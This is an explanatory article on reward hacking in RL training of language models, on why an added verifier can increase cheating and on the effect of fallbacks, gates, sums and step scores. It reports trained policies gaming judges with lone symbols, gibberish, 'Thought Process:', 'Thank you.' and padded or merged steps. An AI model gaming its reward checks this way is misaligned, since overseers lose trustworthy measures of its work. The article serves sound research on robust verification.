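# When adding a verifier makes reward hacking worse

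## How verifiers shape training and how a second check changes what is rewarded

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a problem several times, an automatic checker scores each attempt, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics, where the checker compares a final answer with a known one, and for programming, where it runs the model's code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

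Checkers make mistakes, and a model trained against one can learn to exploit those mistakes to score well instead of solving the problem. A common remedy is to add a second check, which often works. But the second check has flaws too, and in some experiments the model cheated more after researchers added it. Whether this happens depends on how the training algorithm turns scores into behaviour and on which responses the second check moves into or out of the rewarded set.

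### From score to behaviour

The policy is the model being trained. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every response it could give. A verifier is any program or model that scores responses during training, such as an answer matcher, a test suite or a second language model acting as judge. In each training step, the policy produces a group of responses to one prompt, and the verifier scores each response, most often 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters so that responses that scored above the rest of the group become more probable and the others less probable.

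*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm behind much of this work, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Its predecessor, PPO, typically needed a second network of similar size to predict how well a response ought to score. GRPO does without that network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. The advantage of response i, which sets how strongly training reinforces it, is

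A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the response's score, G is the number of responses in the group and std is their standard deviation. A positive advantage raises the probability of the whole response and a negative one lowers it. The full objective also has a penalty, the KL term, that holds the policy near the model it started from, though many later recipes shrink that term or leave it out.

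If the verifier accepts one response in a group of eight, the mean score is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The accepted response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, about +2.65, and each of the seven rejected responses gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, about −0.38. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the general formula for scores of 0 and 1. If the verifier accepts a fraction p of the responses, an accepted response has advantage √((1 − p)/p) and a rejected one has −√(p/(1 − p)). With four of eight accepted, the advantages are +1 and −1. With seven of eight accepted, an accepted response gets only +0.38. If the verifier accepts all eight or none, every score equals the mean and the group has no effect on the policy.

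The formula doesn't refer to correctness. Suppose all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong. A verifier that rejects them all produces no update. A verifier that mistakenly accepts one gives that response an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and penalizes the other seven, including honest near misses. So a second check that accepts a single wrong answer in a group of failures turns a prompt that had no influence on the policy into one that strongly reinforces the cheat. Some later variants of GRPO omit the division by the standard deviation, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The lone accepted response then gets 0.875, compared with 0.5 for an accepted response in a group where half succeed.

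### Verifier errors and reward hacking

A verifier produces a false positive when it accepts a wrong response and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. Which error is more common depends on what the verifier tests. Answer matchers in mathematics mostly produce false negatives. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Judge models tend to produce false positives, and attackers have got some of them to approve a response consisting of a single colon. Depending on which error they see, developers want a second check that accepts wrongly rejected answers or one that blocks wrongly accepted ones.

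The training reward is the score the policy trains on, even when that score is wrong. An oracle is a more trustworthy measure of success, such as a much larger test suite or a stronger judge, that researchers use only to evaluate the policy and never to reward it. Reward hacking means gaining training reward through behaviour that does not achieve the intended task. An isolated false positive becomes reward hacking when the policy learns to reproduce it. This requires a systematic error, one tied to a feature of the response such as a keyword or format, because the policy cannot learn to trigger random errors. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors the policy can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse.

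The formal root of the idea is a definition by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J_proxy(π) for the average reward that policy π earns from the proxy, meaning the imperfect score, and J_true(π) for what it earns from the true objective. The pair is hackable, over a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

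A proxy and a true reward are a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic only, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, though it is worth less to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable, because no switch from one set of rooms to another raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

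The robot example also shows how an added check can cause harm. Adding a reward for the bedroom to the reward for the attic made a hackable proxy safe. If another component adds a second reward of 1 for the attic, the proxy gives 2 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. The attic alone again scores higher than the bedroom and kitchen together, so the proxy is hackable again. The new component rewards something the owner wants, but it upsets the balance between the attic and the bedroom, which the proxy already measured.

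Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies has room for small variations in every direction, two non-constant rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. For a finite set of policies, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists, provided that the records of how often each policy takes each action do not all lie on one line, a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added. A language model's probabilities vary continuously, so almost any flawed verifier counts as hackable both before and after a second check is added. The definition therefore does not distinguish harmful additions from harmless ones. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, which also depends on which policies training finds.

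Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the older definition too strict and define reward hacking relative to a base policy, the behaviour from which training starts. Under their definition, a score is a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and it is hacked only if optimising it leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The correlation requirement excludes cases such as the true reward with its sign flipped. Optimising that score also lowers the true reward, but nobody would call this hacking, because the score was never a reasonable measure.

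### Four ways to join a second check to the first

A fallback accepts a response if either check accepts it. This removes false negatives but may add false positives, and every cheat that passed the first check still passes. A gate accepts a response only if both checks accept it. It may reject both cheats and correct responses that the first check accepted, but it cannot create a false positive. *IFDECORATOR* (2025), a system for training models to follow instructions, uses a gate that requires a response to pass scripted checks, a judge's criteria and an added check on whether it fulfils the instruction's intent. A weighted sum adds the two scores, so a response can earn part of the reward by satisfying one check. The fourth method uses a cheating detector and either subtracts a penalty from the reward for flagged responses or filters those responses out.

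This example shows how each method changes the mix of responses that training reinforces. Suppose the verifier accepts 21% of a policy's responses to a prompt: 20% that are correct and 1% that are cheats. Cheats then make up 1/21, or 4.8%, of rewarded responses. A fallback that accepts a further 3% of responses that are correct and 2% that are wrong raises the share of wrong responses to 3/26, or 11.5%. A gate that rejects half the accepted correct responses and none of the cheats raises it to 1/11, or 9.1%, although it adds no false positives. The error rates also assume that 25% of all responses are correct, so the first check accepts 20% and wrongly rejects the other 5%. The last row adds a detector that filters out 80% of the cheats and, by mistake, 10% of the correct responses.

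| Reward | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Cheats among rewarded | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 20% | 1% | 4.8% | 1.3% | 20% |
| With the fallback | 23% | 3% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 8% |
| With the gate | 10% | 1% | 9.1% | 1.3% | 60% |
| With the filter | 18% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 28% |

In the fallback row, the cheats' share of the reward more than doubled, even though the fallback improved the verifier by ordinary standards. Total mistakes fell from 6 to 5 per hundred responses, and the Youden index, a standard summary equal to one minus the sum of the two error rates, rose from 0.79 to 0.88. Gupta and Joshi report that this index determines the speed of learning when errors are random.

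A fallback raises the cheats' share whenever wrong responses make up a larger fraction of what it newly admits than of what the first check accepted. Here the fallback rescues 3 points of correct responses, so the share rises if it also admits more than 0.15 points of wrong ones. A gate or a filter raises the share whenever it rejects a larger fraction of the correct responses than of the cheats. If it rejects half of each, the share stays at 4.8% and fewer responses are rewarded.

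### Why the share matters, and where training departs from it

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) build their analysis on a good theoretical reason to watch this share. Suppose training reaches the exact optimum of average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The new probability of a response is then its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled, where r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. All accepted responses have r = 1, so their probabilities grow by the same factor, and the ratio of cheats to correct answers among them does not change on a given prompt. As the penalty weakens, the policy comes to give only accepted responses. On the prompt above, it would end up cheating 4.8% of the time with the first check alone, 11.5% with the fallback and 9.1% with the gate.

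Real training moves away from this baseline because the same parameters are used for every prompt. Li and colleagues measured this drift in a setting small enough to compute exactly, with a tiny transformer, 64 multiplication problems, and a verifier that accepted the right product and a planted wrong answer. They held the number of errors per problem constant and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, planted wrong answers made up 12.8% of the rewarded responses. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, their share fell to 2.5%, because that answer was penalised on every other problem. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64, the share ended at 16.0% on average, an increase within the margin of error. At a higher learning rate, the increase was large and appeared in all ten runs. When the policy had separate parameters for each problem,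 the share did not depend on how many problems had the same wrong answer. This toy experiment suggests that a second check does the most damage when it makes the same mistake on every problem.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study the same quantity, cheats as a share of accepted responses, which they call the hacked share. They find a feedback loop. Cheats contribute to each update in proportion to this share, so the larger it is, the more strongly training increases it. The parameter changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones can strengthen or weaken the loop, because they may favour cheats more or less than they favour correct responses. In the paper's simulations with a simple policy, correctness rose along with reward when the starting share was 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%. Those thresholds are specific to the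 simulations, but they give a reason to worry about a check that raises the starting share, even when the increase looks small compared with the number of correct answers the check rescues.

### Sums and penalties

When rewards take more than two values, the filter argument no longer shows that training preserves the original mix. Suppose a first check gives 1 for an accepted answer and a second gives 0.5 for some visible feature. A cheat that passes both gets 1.5, while a correct answer without the feature gets 1. At the idealised optimum, training has multiplied the odds of the cheat relative to that correct answer by e^(0.5/β), which is about 148 if β is 0.1.

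Under GRPO, giving the second check a small weight often doesn't limit its influence. Suppose all eight responses in a group are wrong, and the one with the feature scores 0.5 while the others score 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.5, so that response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if the second check had been the whole reward. If one of the other seven is instead correct but lacks the feature, it gets +2.33, the wrong response with the feature still gets +0.90, and the remaining six get −0.54 each. Training then reinforces both the correct answer and the feature.

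Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe a related loss of information. With two checks worth one point each and two responses per group, the totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all produce the same pair of advantages. If one response passes neither check, the other gets the same credit for passing one check as for passing both. Not dividing by the standard deviation separates some of these cases, but in their tool-calling experiment the policy then failed to learn the required format. Their algorithm normalises each reward separately before applying the weights, so the weights have an effect again, but it does not correct errors in the checks.

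Liu and colleagues also found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the policy often optimizes the easier one even if its weight is low. They address this by adding a gate to the sum, so that the policy receives the easier reward only when the harder one has reached a threshold. In the example above, the wrong response would then get no reward for its decoration if the first check rejected it. A wrong response that passed the first check could still receive both rewards.

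The way a detector's penalty is applied affects what training rewards. If the penalty is smaller than the reward, a detected cheat keeps a positive score, which can still be the highest in a group where the other responses fail. If the score is set to zero instead, the flagged response counts as a failure, and training makes it less likely whenever another response in the group succeeds. Removing the response from the group has a weaker effect, because training then makes it neither more nor less likely. Since the penalty applies only to what the detector flags, a policy can avoid it either by no longer cheating or by cheating in a way the detector misses.

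### Testing an added check against its absence

None of this shows up in the training reward, which can rise in every one of these situations. Moya and colleagues prove that better logging would not solve the problem. The same verifier could be used in two worlds, one where every accepted response is correct and one where some are wrong. In both worlds, the verifier returns the same scores, the policy receives the same updates, and the records match, so any alarm based only on those records goes off equally often in each. Telling the worlds apart requires outside information about correctness, which the oracle provides.

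The test for each case therefore compares two training runs that start from the same policy, one with the added check and one without. The check made reward hacking worse if the policy trained with it cheats more, as judged by an oracle.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, come close to the ideal form of such an experiment. They trained a model to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. The program covers only 124,416 situations, so another program can compute exactly which facts settled each decision. They used deliberately flawed verifiers as the reward, scored every response against the exact computation too, and ran controls that used this exact score as the reward. Under one flawed verifier, the reported reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The controls rose to 0.871 on average, so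 the loss relative to them was 0.204, about three times the drop from before to after training. A control with a perfect reward shows how much a flawed verifier lowers the true score, but not whether adding a second check helps or hurts. Testing that requires a control trained on the first check alone.

This standard excludes some striking failures. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits and a prompt hint that got only those two right. After GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. This is severe reward hacking, but it involved a single bad verifier, so it isn't evidence about the effect of adding one. A high rate of cheating after a verifier is added doesn't count either if the rate was just as high before, because that shows only that the added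 check failed to help.

A policy may also have cheated before training began. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, try to separate old failures from new ones by looking only at prompts where the trained model earns more reward than its starting version did. If cheating is more common on those prompts than overall, the gains in reward came disproportionately from cheating. The measure is useful but not conclusive, because it does not check whether the starting model was already cheating on the same prompt. Comparison with a parallel run without the added check accounts for earlier cheating more directly, since both runs start with the same tendency to cheat.

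Adding a check has sometimes reduced cheating and sometimes increased it. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an agent learned to overwhelm a judge by stuffing code into its actions, and that adding a style check stopped it. When Yao and colleagues added a keyword check for visual evidence, cheating rose. Either kind of result needs support from several runs, because a comparison of one run with the check and one without could show a rise or a fall by chance. In the experiment by Li and colleagues where one wrong answer passed on every problem, ten runs that differed only in their random seed ended with cheats making up between 2% and 56% of rewarded responses.

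## Mathematics: a judge model added to rescue rejected answers

Answer matchers in mathematics often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 45° where the reference gives π/4. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used matchers on the answers of a strong reasoning model. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was about 99% or higher for all three. Recall, the share of correct answers that are accepted, averaged 86% for the simplest matcher and 92% and 93% for the other two. Recall was lower for stronger models and harder problems, and it fell below 60% on general science questions.

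Huang and colleagues added a judge model as a fallback to recover these answers. An off-the-shelf judge improved the trained policy. They then trained the same judge further on examples of the task, which made it more accurate. With the more accurate judge, the policy learned to cheat, and on a second dataset it performed worse than a policy trained with the matcher alone.

### Why a fallback can only widen what training rewards

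The judge reads an answer only after the matcher has rejected it, so it can accept more answers but can't reject correct ones that the matcher accepted. On DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, the off-the-shelf judge alone accepted only 77% of correct answers, partly because small models overthink easy comparisons. The matcher alone accepted 93.5%, and adding the judge raised this to 97%.

When the judge is a fallback, any wrong answer it accepts is rewarded, even if the matcher rejected that answer. For example, the matcher reliably rejects a stray bracket offered as the answer to a sum, but the bracket then goes to the judge. The combination's false positive rate is therefore at least as high as the judge's own.

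Adding a judge appeared to do little damage on ordinary answers. On DeepScaleR, 0.5% of the answers accepted by the matcher alone were wrong, compared with 1.4% when the off-the-shelf judge was added and 1.7% when the fine-tuned one was. The off-the-shelf judge nearly tripled the share of wrong answers, yet the policy trained with it was better. This is probably because most of these errors were scattered misjudgements, which tended to fade in the toy experiment by Li and colleagues. A test set of honest answers contains none of the tricks that a policy could reuse across problems.

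### The same judge before and after fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as the policy. They trained it with GRPO on DeepScaleR, sampling eight responses to each of 1,024 problems at every step, with no KL penalty. The off-the-shelf judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, is a small general-purpose model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They used GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, as the oracle to score responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. Its verdicts had agreed closely with those of human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93).

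With the matcher alone, the policy averaged 55.0 on six mathematics benchmarks. With the off-the-shelf judge added, it averaged 57.3, and the training reward stayed close to the oracle's score. Training took about a quarter longer. Both averages come from the best checkpoint of a single run, so some of the 2.3-point gain could be luck. But the policy averaged a similar 57.0 when the added judge was instead general-verifier, a model of the same size that another group had fine-tuned.

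Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their own judge. They collected a stronger model's answers to 1,000 DeepScaleR problems, sampled the judge's verdicts on those answers, and trained the judge on about 20,000 verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers the matcher had rejected, the judge's average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

Training with this judge went normally for about 450 steps. Then the training reward surged, the oracle's score fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or a long string of gibberish. In one example, the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy answered "{". In its written reasoning, the judge misread this as {0.3}, a set containing 0.3, and concluded that the two answers were equivalent. In another, the judge copied out a line of random characters and declared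 it equal to 2039191 without comparing anything. The judge had been fine-tuned to match labels from GPT-4o, which also served as the oracle.

GRPO reinforces a trick like this most strongly on problems the policy cannot solve, where it may be the only response accepted. Training can therefore favor the trick even if the judge usually rejects it.

On DeepScaleR, the comparison with the matcher alone depends on when training stops. The best checkpoint with the fine-tuned judge scored 55.6, slightly above the matcher's 55.0, so a developer who stopped before the collapse would have seen no harm. On Skywork-OR1, a harder mathematics dataset, adding the judge hurt even at the best checkpoint, which scored 55.5 against 58.7 for the matcher alone.

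The gap was wider on WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset covering subjects such as physics and finance, where the training reward diverged from the oracle's score after about 200 steps. The policy ended at 35.9 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 41.4 with the matcher alone and 36.4 before training. General-verifier improved on the matcher on both datasets, reaching 60.6 on the mathematics benchmarks and 45.0 on GPQA-Diamond, so fine-tuning a judge and using it as a fallback is not harmful in itself.

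### How readily judges accept nonsense

After finding these exploits, Huang and colleagues tested a range of judges on 471 DeepScaleR problems, replacing the answers with 13 kinds of fake, including lone symbols, random characters, hidden instructions and bare assertions that the answer was correct. The off-the-shelf judge accepted 12.3% of the fakes on average, and fine-tuning raised this to 18.8%. General-verifier accepted 7.7%. Models specialised in mathematics did badly. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for example, accepted 77.9% of the fakes that came with an empty explanation of why they were right.

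Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the same weakness when one of their training runs collapsed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, and used the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of the trained policy's outputs were only the words "Thought Process:", and the judge marked about 90% of the policy's outputs correct. The run included a KL penalty, but it was too weak to prevent the collapse.

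This run shows what a fallback can let in, because a fallback accepts everything its judge accepts. It doesn't show the effect of adding a check, because it had no matcher. The comparison is also limited because Zhao and colleagues' judge read the whole response, while the judges in Huang and colleagues' experiments saw only the extracted final answer, which rules out an exploit consisting of an opening phrase with no answer after it.

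Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty responses on five sets of questions. The responses were a blank space, three punctuation marks and openers such as "Solution" in several languages. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Acceptance varied widely by phrase. On grade-school problems, GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6% of the time.

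The two studies got very different results for Qwen2.5-72B. In Huang and colleagues' test, it accepted 0.4% of answers that were a lone symbol. In Zhao and colleagues' test, it accepted a lone colon on 49% to 91% of questions, depending on the dataset. The most likely reason is the difference in prompts. Huang and colleagues left the question out when they prompted off-the-shelf judges, and told them to reject nonsensical answers. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their prompt, the model's acceptance rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and from 87.6% to zero on grade-school problems. They suggest that a large judge given the question may solve it and compare its own solution with the reference, ignoring the response.

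The two 1.5B judges differed in both fine-tuning and prompt. The fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question and lacked the instruction about nonsense, so the experiment can't separate the contributions of fine-tuning and prompting to the failure. The prompt can't fully explain the failure, because the policy didn't exploit general-verifier, which also received the question.

### Judges that classify without writing out their reasoning

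Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, fine-tuned language models to return a direct verdict of correct or incorrect, and these were the most resistant judges in Huang and colleagues' test. The 3-billion-parameter version accepted 0.4% of the fakes on average and the half-billion-parameter version accepted 0.1%, so size doesn't explain their resistance.

Huang and colleagues also trained a policy on DeepScaleR with the 3-billion-parameter xVerify as the fallback. At the seven checkpoints they report, up to step 550, the training reward exceeded the oracle's score by less than 0.004, and the gap did not grow. Accuracy on AIME24, a hard competition exam, reached 21.7%, compared with 20.4% at the best checkpoint trained with the off-the-shelf judge and 15.3% at the best one trained with the matcher. They report no average over the six benchmarks for this run. The gap would also be small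 if the policy had learned a trick that fools both xVerify and GPT-4o, but such a policy would be unlikely to keep improving on AIME24.

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast. One is that written reasoning gives an attacker another way to influence the verdict, since a misleading answer can steer the text that comes before it. The other is that training on correct-or-incorrect labels teaches a judge to ignore surface features unrelated to correctness.

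Zhao and colleagues' results are evidence against written reasoning as the main cause. Their judges answered only YES or NO, and several accepted most of the empty responses. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) also describes short token sequences that flip such binary verdicts. When Zhao and colleagues asked judges to reason first and took the majority of five verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. In Huang and colleagues' training runs, the off-the-shelf judge and general-verifier both wrote their reasoning, and the policy exploited neither.

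The evidence more strongly supports the idea that training on labels helps. Zhao and colleagues tested a judge that another group had trained from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 160,000 YES-or-NO verdicts. It accepted 1.1% of the empty responses, compared with 12.6% for the original model, though both gave only a verdict. The choice of examples also matters. When Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 meaningless opening sentences labelled NO, a form of judge hardening, the rate fell to 0.1%.

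xVerify's training examples may also explain much of its advantage. Chen and colleagues trained it on 43,204 labelled examples, built from 15 models' responses to 17 datasets and rewritten in many formats. Huang and colleagues trained their judge on answers to only 1,000 problems, all produced by one strong model. Neither study separated the effect of the examples from that of written reasoning, which would require training one model twice on the same examples, with and without written reasoning, and attacking both versions.

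### TinyV, a fallback that helped

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, built a similar fallback and found no sign of collapse. They found that 38.5% of 226,000 responses rejected by a matcher called Prime Verifier were correct, based on agreement between two language models. A manual check of 200 of the responses counted as correct found one mistake. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer True or False and consulted it whenever the matcher rejected a response.

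| Policy and reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, matcher alone | 58.64 | 72.40 | 44.58 | 31.65 | 51.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.68 | 73.40 | 43.37 | 32.40 | 54.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, matcher alone | 62.65 | 79.80 | 48.19 | 38.04 | 57.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.08 | 80.80 | 53.01 | 37.00 | 59.97 |

Most of the improvement came from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues assembled from questions on which the matcher had rejected correct answers. Without it, the average gain shrinks to 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The gain on HardVerify-Math is still a benefit, and an expected one, because the fallback exists to reward correct answers in unusual forms. The other benchmarks have simpler answers, so the fallback has fewer wrongly rejected ones to rescue.

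Xu and colleagues don't report a false positive rate for TinyV and did not attack it with fake answers. Its training data included as many wrong answers as correct ones, but the wrong answers came from models trying to solve the problem, so they don't show how TinyV would respond to a bracket or a line of random characters.

The training run was also short, which gave the policy little chance to discover how to exploit TinyV. It made twelve passes through 5,000 problems with eight responses per problem each time, or 480,000 responses in total, while Huang and colleagues' policy had produced about 3.7 million by step 450. The absence of a collapse is good evidence that TinyV works for a run of that length, but weak evidence that it would keep working in one several times longer.

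Xu and colleagues also trained a version of TinyV that writes an analysis before its verdict. Policies trained with the two versions performed about equally well, another sign that written reasoning doesn't necessarily make a judge fail. They chose the version without the analysis because training with the other took nearly three times as long.

### Accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict safety

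Developers often choose a judge by how well it agrees with human graders or a stronger model. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements, this agreement revealed little about how well a judge resists cheating. Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter judge trained on YES-or-NO verdicts agreed almost equally well with people on a sample of ordinary responses, with kappas of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.91, but they accepted 66.8%, 14.6% and 1.1% of the empty responses, respectively.

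Huang and colleagues used four fallback judges, so we can compare the judges' accuracy with what happened in training. The precision and recall figures below are averages over four mathematics datasets and cover only answers that the matcher had rejected.

| Fallback judge | Precision | Recall | Fakes accepted | Training on DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 12.3% | No hacking seen |
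| Fine-tuned 1.5B | 0.73 | 0.62 | 18.8% | Hacked from about step 450 |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 7.7% | No hacking seen |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.4% | No hacking seen |

The judge that failed was the more accurate of the two 1.5B versions, so a developer choosing between them on accuracy would have picked it. General-verifier was the most accurate of all four judges, and choosing it would have avoided the failure.

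The share of fakes accepted was a better guide, since the policy exploited the judge with the highest share. But four judges are a small sample, and the average hides how the judges handled the exploits that the policy actually found. The off-the-shelf judge accepted 23.6% of lone symbols, not far below the fine-tuned judge's 29.5%, and 20.8% of gibberish strings, about twice the fine-tuned judge's 10.6%. Yet the policy exploited only the fine-tuned judge. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the off-the-shelf judge's flaws, while Gupta and Joshi point to a later experiment in which the damage also depended on how often the policy produced the trigger before training.

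## Mathematics: scoring the steps as well as the answer

A check on the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a careful derivation. When the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, they also all get zero advantage, so the check has no effect on the policy. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with an answer check alone, and the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% and then declined.

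Scoring the steps of a solution could help with both problems, because step scores can separate two responses that reach the same answer and can show where a long solution went wrong. Process reward models already scored steps, but developers had mostly used them to pick the best of several finished solutions, which they do well. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one and used it to choose among 1,024 solutions to each problem in MATH. The chosen solution was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt.

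Training is a harder test, because the policy learns to write solutions that the scorer rates highly. Many of the worst failures come from runs in which step scores replaced the answer check. These runs show what a step scorer can end up rewarding, but not what happens when one is added to an answer check. Fewer experiments used both, and their results depend heavily on how the researchers combined them.

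### How step scores become a reward

Cheng and colleagues split each solution into steps at blank lines. Their process reward model takes the question and the solution up to the end of a step, and gives that step a positive score if it looks correct and a negative score if it looks wrong. They trained the model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled individual steps.

The usual way to use such scores in reinforcement learning is to add them up. Leaving aside any discount for later steps, the credit for step t is then

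G_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_n

where r_t is the score of step t and n is the number of steps. Cheng and colleagues proposed the minimum instead, in a method called PURE. If step w has the lowest score, every step up to and including w gets the credit r_w, and later steps get 0. In practice they multiply each score r_i by the weight e^(−r_i/T) / Σ_j e^(−r_j/T). At their setting of T = 0.1, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score.

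In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried a weighted average, 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y, where k of the n steps are correct and y is 1 or 0 for the whole solution. Tan and colleagues tried multiplying a score for the reasoning by 1 if the answer is right and by 0 if it is wrong.

An invented example shows how differently the four methods treat the same responses. Suppose a scorer gives +1 to each step it accepts and −1 to each step it rejects, and an answer check gives 1 for a right answer. The first column is the answer check's score plus the sum of the step scores, and the second is the answer check's score plus the minimum step score. The product uses the share of accepted steps as the reasoning score. The response in the last row is only "Thank you.", which the scorer accepts as one step.

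| Response | Sum | Minimum | 40/60 average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, 6 accepted steps | 7 | 2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, 3 accepted steps and 3 rejected | 0 | −1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| The same, padded with 6 trivial steps | 6 | −1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Three steps of planning, no answer | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| "Thank you." | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

With the sum, the padded failure earns almost as much as the right answer, and two more trivial steps would put it ahead. The minimum doesn't reward padding, but removing steps never lowers it, so a policy that can't solve the problem earns more from a plan or a pleasantry than from an honest attempt that fails. The average rewards both padding and evasion, though less than it rewards a right answer. The product is the only one of the four that gives every failure a reward of zero.

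The differences matter most on hard problems. When a group contains a single "Thank you." and the rest are genuine attempts that fail, the minimum scores the failed attempts −1 and gives "Thank you." the largest possible advantage. The product scores every response 0, so the group has no effect on training.

### When step scores replace the answer check

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step scores alone. When they summed the scores, the run collapsed at training step 25 because the model learned to plan without solving anything. Asked for the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, it wrote seven steps describing which identities to use and never put in a number. The scorer had rated planning steps highly. In one training example, the response began with three planning steps and then made mistakes in the solution. Summing the scores made the planning steps more likely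 and the faulty steps less likely, so training favoured stopping after the plan. Using the minimum score instead made every step less likely, most of all the first wrong one.

Another exploit came from the training arithmetic, not the scorer. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the average step score of the other responses from each step's score. Suppose that average is 0.2 and two responses each earn 1.0 in total. A response with one step ends up with 0.8, while a response with ten steps ends up with −1, because the average is subtracted ten times. The policy learned to leave out blank lines so its entire solution counted as one step. Switching to a baseline that doesn't grow with the number of steps fixed the problem.

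Using the minimum kept training stable for longer, and the best policy trained on step scores alone averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks, slightly above the 48.3% with the answer check alone. At training step 270, however, the reward rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied only on step scores.

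This happens because the scorer computes each step's score from only the question and the text so far. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, and a full solution could still follow it, so the scorer gives it a high score. Nothing lowers that score if the response ends there. This limitation does little harm in a finished solution, since a later step will contain the answer or a mistake. The policy can exploit it only when it can choose where to stop.

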